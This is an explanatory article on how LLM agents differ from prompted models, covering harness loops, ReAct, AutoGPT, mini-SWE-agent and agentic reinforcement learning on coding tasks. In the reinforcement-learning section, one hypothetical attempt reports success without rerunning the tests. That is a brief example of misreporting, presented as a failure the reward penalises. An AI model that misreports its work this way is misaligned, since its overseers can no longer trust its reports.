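# How LLM Agents Differ from Prompted Models: Interface, Training or System Design

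## What a prompted model and an agent are made of

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. A prompted model is an LLM used for a single exchange, in which a person writes an input, called a prompt, and the model returns one output. An LLM agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to complete a stated task. The program carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back as new input. It continues until the task is complete or the run reaches a limit.

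Researchers and developers disagree about what makes an agent different from a prompted model. Some point to the software around the model, some to training that changes the model itself, and others to how the whole system is organised. All of them are describing the same few parts.

### One call to a model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single call to the model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens one after another, and software converts these back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call.

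A model retains nothing from one call to the next. Chat products appear to remember because their software resends the conversation each time. In the examples in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the greeting "Hello, Claude" takes 12 input tokens and a follow-up question takes 30, because the second request contains the greeting, the reply and the new question. A developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no separate record to check them against. Providers now offer to store the history on their servers, which saves the developer some work. The model still has to process the old text, though, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a stored conversation as input again.

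A model also cannot carry out what it writes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments, for example a request to run the command `npm test`. The text has no effect until the developer's program, or a server belonging to the provider, executes the function and returns the result as text. The model receives a description of each tool and, later, the result, but never the code that produces it.

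However, a single request from a developer can involve several calls to the model. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so one request can return an answer that took several searches. From outside, this looks like a prompted model. The difference between a prompted model and an agent is therefore in what happens between the input and the answer, which you can't determine by counting the user's messages.

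### From one call to a loop

A developer building an agent starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request in every call to the model. Codex adds facts about the run, including the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and the user's shell. The tool definitions come next, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters. For example, Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. These definitions are text in the prompt like everything else, and they specify the form a tool call must take for the program to recognise it.

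The loop itself is short:

```
history = [system_prompt, tool_definitions, task]
steps = 0
while steps < max_steps:
    output = model(history)
    history.append(output)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    history.append(result)
    steps = steps + 1
return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

The model appears only in the fourth line. The rest is ordinary code. This code, the system prompt and the tools make up the harness (often called the "scaffold"). If a developer deletes the loop and returns the first output, a prompted model remains.

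The history grows with every pass. After a tool call, Codex appends the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output without changing anything earlier, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call takes in roughly *nk* tokens and the whole run takes in *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens add up to about five million tokens of input, although the final history holds only 100,000. Bolin explains that caching removes most of the extra computation, because the server can reuse its earlier work on an unchanged prefix. The context window is a harder limit, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the original. This is called context compaction.

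Under the stopping rule in the sixth line, an output without a tool call ends the run, whether or not the task is done. The final message may well be a question for the user. Developers therefore add other limits. The software kit described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets them cap the number of tool-use steps or the money spent. Neither cap is on by default, and without one a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Developers can also block particular calls, in which case the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

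### ReAct

The pattern took its usual form in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. Earlier, WebGPT (2021) had trained a model to operate a web browser, and Inner Monologue (2022) had fed observations back to a model that planned a robot's actions. Yao and colleagues credit Inner Monologue as the first closed loop of this kind. They added free-form reasoning between the actions.

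At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct expands the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action *â*ₜ from *L*, called a "thought", does not change the environment and produces no observation. It is added to the context, *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), which is the input for the model's next output.

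The main experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with its weights frozen. The researchers put a few complete trajectories in the prompt instead of training the model. Each trajectory was a human-written record of thoughts, actions and observations. They used six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, a fact-checking test. The model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, and it had up to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever.

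ReAct had mixed results against chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in a single output without tools. It scored slightly lower on HotpotQA (27.4% to 29.4%) and higher on Fever (60.9% to 56.3%). Its gains were larger on interactive tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best prompt with actions but no thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time and the prompt without thoughts 30%, while human experts reached 60%. Both prompts ran in a loop in ALFWorld and WebShop, so these comparisons measure the effect of adding reasoning, not the effect of the loop itself.

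*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance of ReAct prompting on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt that performance. This criticism concerns why the prompts worked, not the reason-and-act loop itself, which is still in use. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, finds that the coding agents of four major providers all use such a loop, now with the option of delegating work to subagents.

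The ReAct paper also contains an early hint that the weights matter. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct did worst of the four methods compared when the models were only prompted, but best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories.

### A failing test, fixed both ways

Suppose a programmer has a file, `auth.ts`, that handles logins. Three of its tests fail because the code compares an expiry time in seconds with the current time in milliseconds, so every login looks expired.

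If the programmer sends a prompted model only the sentence "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the input includes nothing from the disk, so the output can only be general advice, a guess or a request for the file. With the file and the test results pasted in, a good model will probably return the corrected line. But the programmer has to run the tests, choose what to paste, copy the fix into the file and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the programmer has to repeat these steps, which a harness does automatically.

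Anthropic uses the same request to illustrate its agent loop. Spread over five calls to the model, with the details of this bug filled in, the trajectory looks like this:

| Call | New in the model's input | Model's output | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool definitions, the request | Tool call: run `npm test` | Runs the tests, appends the results |
| 2 | Test results: three failures, all "token expired" | Tool call: read `auth.ts` and its test file | Appends the text of both files |
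| 3 | The two files | Tool call: edit `auth.ts` to convert seconds to milliseconds | Changes the file, appends a confirmation |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | Tool call: run `npm test` | Runs the tests, appends the results |
| 5 | Test results: all three pass | A short report, with no tool call | Ends the loop, shows the report to the user |

The second column lists only the new input at each call. By the fifth call, the input also contains every earlier entry in that column and the four tool calls. The model's only information about the disk is what the harness has appended, and it keeps nothing between calls. Since the history is text, a developer could give it to a different model at the fourth call and the run would continue.

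In the single-prompt version, a person chose everything in the input. Here the model's own outputs brought in the test results and the source code, and so helped determine what it received next. This is how the run gets from a one-line request to a tested fix, but a bad step also stays in the history and can mislead later ones. Yao and colleagues saw both effects when they examined failed HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

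### Who decides the next step

A program can call a model many times and give it tools without being what most developers call an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which "predefined code paths" control the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs the process.

A workflow for the same bug might run the tests, put the results and the text of `auth.ts` into a prompt, apply the model's correction and run the tests again, up to three times. It has a model, tools and a loop, but a programmer set the order of the steps in advance. If the fault is in another file, the workflow will never open that file, because no step does so. In the agent version, the model can call a tool to open that file as soon as the test results point to it.

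This makes the loop a less reliable marker of an agent than it seems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from workflows and prompts by a loop of planning, acting and observing. But one of Anthropic's standard workflows is also a loop, in which one model call drafts a text and another criticises it. The better test is who chooses the next step, though it too has borderline cases. Anthropic classes the "orchestrator-workers" design as a workflow, although its central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand. Weber cites authors who class the same design as autonomous, because a model determines how many calls the system makes.

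The choice between the two matters most in open environments. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an environment as anything that holds a state, takes an action, updates the state and returns an observation. An environment is open to the extent that nobody can list its possible states in advance, actions have lasting effects, and no fixed number of steps is enough. The Wikipedia interface in the ReAct experiments was nearly closed, because it allowed only three kinds of action, capped the number of steps and did not let the model edit pages. WebShop offered far more variety, with 1.18 million products, but the model could not make real purchases. Yao and colleagues restricted both environments to limit the harm a model could do.

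A programmer's computer is open on all counts. The shell accepts any command, a deleted file stays deleted, and the number of steps depends on what turns up along the way. Anthropic recommends agents for problems of this type and workflows where predictability matters more, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. A reader can ignore a bad answer from a prompted model, whereas by the time anyone reads an agent's report, a bad command has already run. (Reid and colleagues use "open environments" for something else: public infrastructure where agents of different owners meet under no central authority.)

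### What people call an agent

People disagreed about what an agent is before LLMs existed, and they still do. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Willison, a software developer, collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This matches the pseudocode above, and he thinks most people who build such systems now mean roughly this. In October 2025, he found OpenAI giving the press a vaguer definition, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which mentions neither tools nor a loop.

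Academic definitions vary even more. Weber counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent, with or without tools, so the single prompt about `auth.ts` qualifies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, requires goals, perception, decisions, actions and, most importantly, learning from experience. The five-call run meets the learning requirement only if adding test results to the context counts as learning, because the weights never change and the next run starts with an empty history.

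*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes replacing the single label "agent" with minimum criteria and a set of dimensions that vary by degree. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and existing laws mostly cover such systems under broader terms such as "AI system".

Terms for the software around the model also vary. In the broad usage, "harness" means everything except the model. Hugging Face also describes a narrower usage, in which the harness is only the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and stops the run, while the "scaffold" is what the model works from, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. By that definition, the first line of the pseudocode is scaffold and the loop is harness. Reid and colleagues also distinguish the two terms, but they use "scaffold" for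 the additional software that gives the model access to tools, memory and planning modules. The two distinctions only partly overlap, which is a good reason to prefer the broad usage unless a source depends on the distinction.

### Three meanings of "architectural"

People often ask whether agents differ "architecturally" from prompted models. The answer depends on what they mean by the word.

Strictly speaking, "architecture" means the structure of the neural network itself, such as the transformer used in most current LLMs. An agent doesn't need a different architecture from a prompted model. The main ReAct experiments and their single-call baselines both used PaLM-540B, and Anthropic offers the same models through the same interface for one-off messages and for custom agent loops.

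Others mean the trained weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Two models can share a network architecture and still behave differently because their training differed. Here the answer varies from model to model. Anthropic describes its standard formats for running shell commands and editing text as "trained-in", meaning that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that used exactly these formats. It reports that Claude calls such tools more reliably than custom equivalents. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the ability of agents now in production to targeted training by the organisations that make the models. They name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on results that a program can check, such as whether tests pass. When the results come from whole multi-step runs in an environment, the method is called agentic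 reinforcement learning.

"Architecture" can also mean how the model, memory, tools and control code fit together. Anthropic uses the word this way when it calls the difference between workflows and agents an "important architectural distinction". The two ways of fixing `auth.ts` have different architectures in this sense, even if the model weights are identical.

Much of the disagreement about agents comes from stressing one of these meanings over the others. Some people see an agent as the same model behind a different interface. They point out that the network and its weights can stay exactly as they were, as when AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, ran the existing GPT-4 in a loop. Others see agents as models trained differently, so they emphasize the weights and treat the loop as the easy part. A third group sees the agent as the whole system and argues that the model is one of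 several components in its architecture. Hugging Face locates an agent's policy partly in the weights and partly in the software around them, and experiments can test how much each contributes.

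## The view that an agent is the same model behind a different interface

An agent makes an ordinary call to a model at every step, and the run does not change the model's weights. On this view, "agent" describes a way of using a model. A developer who moves from single prompts to an agent changes only what goes into the model and what happens to its output.

Many people who build agents for a living hold this view, and some have tried to show it by building one in public. Ball (2025), in *How to Build an Agent*, starts with a 90-line chat program connected to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no tools. Ball tells the model to reply to any question about the weather with `get_weather` and the name of the place. When asked about Munich, the model replies `get_weather(Munich)`. Ball types in the weather by hand, and the model uses it in its answer. Ball then replaces this manual step with code that recognises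 such replies, runs a function and sends back the result. The finished agent uses the same model as the chat program and can edit code, and it has fewer than 400 lines, most of them boilerplate.

In *how to build a coding agent*, Huntley (2025) builds one in 300 lines with five tools, which read, list, edit and search files and run commands. Huntley describes Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as the same kind of loop, in which the model does "all the heavy lifting". *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Eric, 2026) implements the core in about 200 lines. Ball and Huntley both worked on Amp, a commercial coding agent, so they aren't independent sources, but their view is striking coming from people who sell a harness.

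Memory is also consistent with this view. The history serves as short-term memory, and Willison thinks the most promising way to add long-term memory is with another set of tools.

Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, says in the Latent Space podcast interview *Claude Code* that "everything is the model" and that a better model "subsumes everything else". Early versions of Claude Code searched a programmer's files through an index built in advance. The team then let the model run as many ordinary text searches as it needed, and Cherny reports that this beat every alternative "by a lot", though the team judged it mostly by feel. For context compaction, the team tried several schemes and settled on asking Claude to summarise the earlier messages.

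Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, explains why simpler code might work better. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers. Its first agents had thousands of lines of code to control the model's behaviour, and every experiment "fought the framework", so the company started again from a simple loop. The title refers to a lesson from machine learning research that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on hand-crafted human knowledge. A planning module contains a programmer's guess about how to approach a task, and that guess becomes a constraint as models improve. Zunic says 99% of the work is inside the model, but the number is a figure of speech, not a measurement.

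### mini-SWE-agent

The clearest example of a minimal harness is mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. In 2024 the team released SWE-agent, which had special tools and interfaces for language models. A year later they built mini-SWE-agent to see whether an agent a hundred times simpler would work nearly as well. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python, with a bit more code for the environment, the model connection and the start-up script.

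The only tool in mini-swe-agent is bash, a standard command line. The program runs the usual loop, but it extracts each command from the text of the model's reply instead of using the provider's tool-calling interface, so it can run with any model (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). Each command runs in a fresh process, so only changes outside that process, such as edited files, carry over. If the model changes folder, for example, the next step still starts in the original one. The history is strictly linear, so the saved trajectory and the model's input are the same list of messages.

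With this harness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Because the harness keeps a plain-text history, it can switch between models, and the developers also report that switching at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance.

The developers conclude that a useful agent no longer needs much of the machinery they built in 2024. The 74% result supports this conclusion, at least for this kind of task, but doesn't show that a better harness would add nothing. The model also has more to work with than "one tool" suggests, because a shell gives it access to every program on the computer, including compilers, search utilities and the project's own tests. The agent's code is only 100 lines long partly because it relies on programs that other people had already written.

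### AutoGPT

An early version of the same idea, AutoGPT, worked much less well. It came out on March 30, 2023, weeks after GPT-4, and soon became the top trending project on GitHub. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, wanted a program that could pursue long-term objectives without constant human help. The user entered a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. The program put these into a prompt with a list of available commands, such as searching the web and writing files, and called GPT-4 in a loop.

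LangChain, a software library for LLM applications, included a version of this prompt. The prompt instructed the model to make every decision without the user's help, use only the listed commands and call "finish" at the end. It also warned that short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately.

AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break the goal into subtasks in writing at every step, and had no separate algorithm for doing this. Jina AI published one step from VueGPT, an agent for building web applications with the Vue framework. The model's output included its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command. The plan was to check for a new version of Vue, install it if there was one, and otherwise start on a to-do-list website. The criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for the latest version. The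 harness then waited for the user to approve the command, approve several in advance or type in feedback. After the search, the harness added the result to the history, and the model wrote a new plan on the next call. Weng (2023), in an overview of LLM agents, listed subgoals and self-criticism as elements of an agent's planning component, and in AutoGPT both were text that GPT-4 was prompted to write.

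This is why people called AutoGPT a wrapper. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes it as "in essence a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop", with a persistent memory and the ability to write and run code. A plain data file worked just as well as a specialised database for storing that memory.

People rarely meant "wrapper" as a compliment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, observed that the program tended to drift off task, get stuck in loops and leave things unfinished. Most of the reported successes were things that GPT-4 or Bing could do without an "agent wrapper". Analytics India Magazine noted that AutoGPT did not reuse earlier work, so a user who wanted a slightly different second recipe had to pay for the entire process again. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input. A prompt with a full 4,000-word memory, about 5,300 tokens, cost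 16 cents, and fifty such calls cost $8 before any output. One user complained of paying for a run that was stuck in a loop.

In 2023, people explained why agents failed by calling them "just a loop around GPT-4". Two years later, developers said much the same about agents that worked. These remarks are consistent if the loop contributes little and the outcome depends on the model.

### Why nearly the same loop works better now

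Small improvements in a model can have large effects when the model runs in a loop. If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. With 95% success per step, an agent completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. With 99% it does so about 61% of the time, and with 99.9% about 95% of the time. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) uses the same calculation to explain AutoGPT, with a 36% chance of completing 20 steps at 95% each, and calls the program "premature autonomy".

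By the same formula, an agent completes half of its tasks when they are roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps long, which is about 14 steps when *p* is 95%, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. A user who asks one question at a time will hardly notice the difference between 95% and 99%, but in a loop it lets the same software handle tasks five times as long.

Real agents can also repair errors. If an agent notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any damage, its effective success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). The chance of completing 50 steps then looks like this:

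| Success per step at the first try | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 90% |

The repair rates here are illustrative, and the table leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. Still, an agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four in five of its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none.

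Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, describes such repairs in a browser agent with a harness of about 600 lines, some of which the agent can edit. The developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files. When the agent needed one during a task, it searched the helper code, found nothing and wrote the function itself. It then tried to upload a 12-megabyte file through a connection with a limit of about 10 megabytes, read the error message and sent the file in pieces. The developers learned of the new function only when they looked at the code changes.

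Repairs like these require that an error message or a failed test reach the model, and that the model be able to use it. The interface determines whether the information reaches the model. AutoGPT's loop already returned the results of commands in 2023, so the improvement since then probably comes more from models' better use of such information. Some errors cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

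The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 95%, but it completes about 50% of 50-step tasks, not the 8% that the calculation gives. The calculation shows why reliability matters so much, but it is a poor way to forecast how a particular agent will perform.

The interface view also does not explain why agents became more reliable. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, on the sudden improvement in agents around Christmas 2025. Kaiser found the cause hard to identify because harnesses, post-training and the underlying pre-trained models had all changed. Supporters of the interface view also acknowledge that training matters a good deal. Ball says developers train models to use tools, and Huntley warns that "Not all LLMs are agentic".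 The weights stay the same when one model is used in two ways, but the models that run in agent loops today have different weights from GPT-4 in 2023, even if the loops are similar.

### What the loop adds

McAteer writes, "A loop doesn't add capability to a model." That is right if capability means how well the model chooses its next step, but the model and the loop together can do things that a single model call can't.

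An agent can obtain new information as it works, whereas the output of a single model call depends only on the weights, the prompt and chance. Suppose a bug entered a program in one of 1,024 successive versions, and nothing in the prompt or the weights indicates which. However good the model is, its chance of naming the right version in a single call is at most 1 in 1,024. If it can choose versions and run the tests on them, each result can halve the possibilities, so ten tests are enough. A prompted model could write a script that does this search, but something outside the model would have to run it.

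Tools also let other programs do part of the computation. IBM Research's *Large language models revolutionized AI. LLM agents are what’s next* gives the example of an employee who asks how many vacation days are left. The system looks up the facts in the company's database and uses a calculator for the arithmetic. This example is a workflow, so a system can get new information and use outside computation without being an agent.

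A single call can perform only a limited number of steps because its context window is limited. A loop that saves its work to files has no such fixed limit, although its budget may still limit it. Adding storage can greatly extend what a fixed set of rules can compute. A machine with fixed rules and a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether brackets match in a text with unlimited nesting. A Turing machine, which adds an unlimited tape to read and write on, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Its rules stay the same throughout the run, just as a model's weights do. The comparison shows only what is possible in principle, since a model that makes too many errors will fail at long tasks however much storage it has.

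Finally, an agent's actions have lasting effects. Ball defines an agent as an LLM with tools that let it modify something outside the context window. Willison (2025) praises a blunter definition by the software developer Solomon Hykes, who calls an AI agent "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop."

A defender of the interface view can reply that a patient person could do all of this by copying commands out of a chat window and pasting the results back in. This shows that the added abilities don't come from different weights, but the person would be doing the harness's job. The interface view is therefore a claim about where an agent differs from a prompted model, not about how much. Similarly, adding a hard disk to a computer leaves the processor unchanged but still affects what the computer can do.

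### What the view predicts

If an agent's abilities come almost entirely from the model, harnesses should be largely interchangeable once they meet some basic requirements. Zunic's experience shows that these requirements go beyond a bare loop. Browser Use found that agents often finished too early when the loop stopped at the first output without a tool call, so it added a "done" tool that the model must call to end the run. Web page descriptions also added 50 kilobytes or more per request. After twenty requests they came to a megabyte, and the model began to lose track of its task, so the harness now keeps only the last three. Zunic classes retries and context compaction as routine operations rather than part of the agent, but a run that loses track of its task because such code is missing still fails.

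The SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" leaderboard relies on a mild form of this prediction. It runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that differences in score reflect the models, whereas the full leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Even the Bash Only leaderboard assumes that mini-SWE-agent suits all models about equally well. Hugging Face expects harnesses to matter more, and writes that two products with the same model can feel completely different.

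The view also predicts that a better model in an old harness should help more than a new harness around an old model, and that developers should be able to delete code as models improve. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports signs of this at Anthropic, where the team recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. Examples in the prompt are no longer best practice with the newest models, and lists of prohibitions can make the results worse. However, the team could also have made this cut if training had moved the deleted instructions into the weights.

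Early comparisons of harnesses only partly support the first prediction. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses and found that the harness changed pass rates by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that harnesses explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. The evidence that harnesses are interchangeable is therefore weaker for cost than for pass rates.

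## The view that agents are models trained differently

AutoGPT in 2023 and mini-SWE-agent in 2025 ran their models in much the same loop, with very different results. An obvious explanation is that the models had changed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to continue text and answer people. Developers now also train models on long runs of tool use, and on this view that training is what makes a model an agent.

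### Pipelines and model-native agents

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. The survey describes a shift from "pipeline-based" to "model-native" agents and gives a formula for each. Both formulas use a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. The policy of a language model with weights θ is π_θ, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model chooses action *a* in state *s*.

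The formula for a pipeline-based agent is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here *a* is the action the agent takes, and f_pipeline is the workflow or prompt that people wrote around the model. The model proposes an action, and the pipeline constrains or changes it before the agent takes it. In the workflow for `auth.ts`, f_pipeline includes the decisions to run the tests first and to stop after three tries.

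For a model-native agent, the formula is

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The symbol π_agent is the policy of the whole agent, and ≡ means that the two policies are identical. The formula no longer includes the pipeline. Planning, tool use and memory management are now behaviours of the model, and developers improve the agent by adjusting θ.

The distinction between pipeline-based and model-native agents differs from the one between workflows and agents. Sang and colleagues class ReAct as pipeline-based because a prompt elicits its pattern of reasoning and acting, even though the model chooses every step. The same loop could therefore run a pipeline-based agent with one model and a model-native agent with another, and a reader might not be able to tell their trajectories apart.

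They argue against relying on prompts because pretraining text contains many questions and answers but few records of the steps in between. A prompt with worked examples gets a model to imitate such steps, but the imitation is fragile when a new task differs from the examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce recorded trajectories, but writing down every search and decision behind a research report is very expensive. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these records, only a way to judge the result.

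Sang and colleagues add that recordings show what people tend to do, not what an action causes. For example, a log of clicks shows that users often press a particular button on a screen, but a model that presses the button itself also receives the result. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, define agentic LLMs by what they do (reason, act and interact), regardless of where those abilities come from. But they too value interaction as a source of new training data, now that better text is hard to find.

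### How agentic reinforcement learning works

The method treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and possibly a reward. For an LLM agent, the state is usually the context, and an action is the model's next output, such as a tool call. (Strictly, the files on the disk belong to the state as well.)

The aim is to find weights that earn as much reward as possible on average. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes this as

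*J*(π_θ) = 𝔼[*R*(*y*)], with *q* ∼ *D* and *y* ∼ π_θ(· | *q*, *E*)

A task *q* comes from a training set *D*. The model and the tool environment *E* together produce a trajectory *y*, which receives a reward *R*(*y*). The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over tasks and trajectories.

Training starts with the current model attempting the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The attempts differ because the model's outputs are sampled randomly. Suppose a model makes four attempts at `auth.ts`. In one it converts seconds to milliseconds and all the tests pass. In the others it edits the wrong function, runs out of steps, or reports success without rerunning the tests.

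A program then checks the final state of each copy. The simplest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so the four copies get 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used a finer reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model. Each attempt scored the fraction of the requested checks it passed, so passing 3 out of 12 scored 0.25. An attempt that broke any test of existing behaviour scored 0, even if it passed all 12 checks.

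The next step is to compare the attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives attempt *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed attempt gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the model's outputs in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

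If all the attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens 66% of the time with pass-or-fail rewards and eight attempts, if each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. They gave partial credit for this reason.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the last attempt gets −1.73 and the others +0.58, the same values as if the last attempt had failed and earned 0. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, left out the division for this reason when training a coding model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

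An attempt may have a hundred steps, but the reward arrives only once, at the end. The simplest way to assign credit is to give every step the same advantage. In the successful attempt at `auth.ts`, a pointless file search gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the bug, and a sensible first step in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Over many attempts such errors partly cancel out, because useful steps turn up more often in successful ones. The signal still gets weaker as attempts get longer. Sang and colleagues describe several methods that assign credit to individual steps, for example by splitting the final reward according to how much progress each step made.

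The trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as test results. Trainers leave this text out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form, training adjusts the weights to increase

*A*ᵢ × Σₜ *m*ₜ log π_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the *t*th token of the trajectory. The mask *m*ₜ is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if a tool did. Without the mask, the update would also train the model to write test results itself. The results remain in the context, so they still influence the model's later outputs. Real algorithms also limit how far one update can change the model. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

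This training does not require a new network architecture. Mehta and colleagues froze Kimi's original weights and trained a small correction to them using LoRA. For a weight matrix *W*, LoRA learns two thin matrices *B* and *A* and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The sum has the same shape as *W*, so the result is the same transformer with different weights. Cursor updated all the weights of its model during reinforcement learning. It also added layers that predict several tokens at once, but did so to make the model run faster.

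### Planning, tools and memory

In some early systems, the model translated a task into a formal language and a separate, conventional planning program looked for a solution. Later systems, including AutoGPT, prompted the model to write a plan. According to Sang and colleagues, planning moved into the model's weights with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that rewarding the final result was enough to train this reasoning, without grading the steps. Much of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding problems that a model can answer in one output, so it is more about planning as a form of reasoning than about planning while acting.

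Tool use came next, at first as a single function call that a model wrote in response to a request. Prompts later extended this to a loop. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to use which tool as part of its reasoning. To train Kimi K2, Moonshot AI generated tool-use trajectories on a large scale and then applied several stages of reinforcement learning.

Developers have only begun to train models to manage memory themselves. The survey's examples include models trained to handle longer inputs and MemAct, in which the model learns to manage its context by calling a tool. The more recent Composer 2 learned to compact its context. During training, the final reward applies to the model's summaries as well as its actions, so summaries that lose vital information become less likely. Cursor reports that this method produces fewer errors and uses far fewer tokens than a separate compaction prompt.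 Claude Code uses a prompt for compaction, so the same function can come from either training or system design.

Whole products have moved in the same direction. Google's first Deep Research agent used an engineered pipeline to manage its searches and write the report, whereas OpenAI trained a version of o3 for the entire process. Early agents for graphical interfaces gave a general model a structured description of the screen and translated its answers into taps and swipes. UI-TARS learned from recorded examples to produce such actions directly, and later systems added reinforcement learning.

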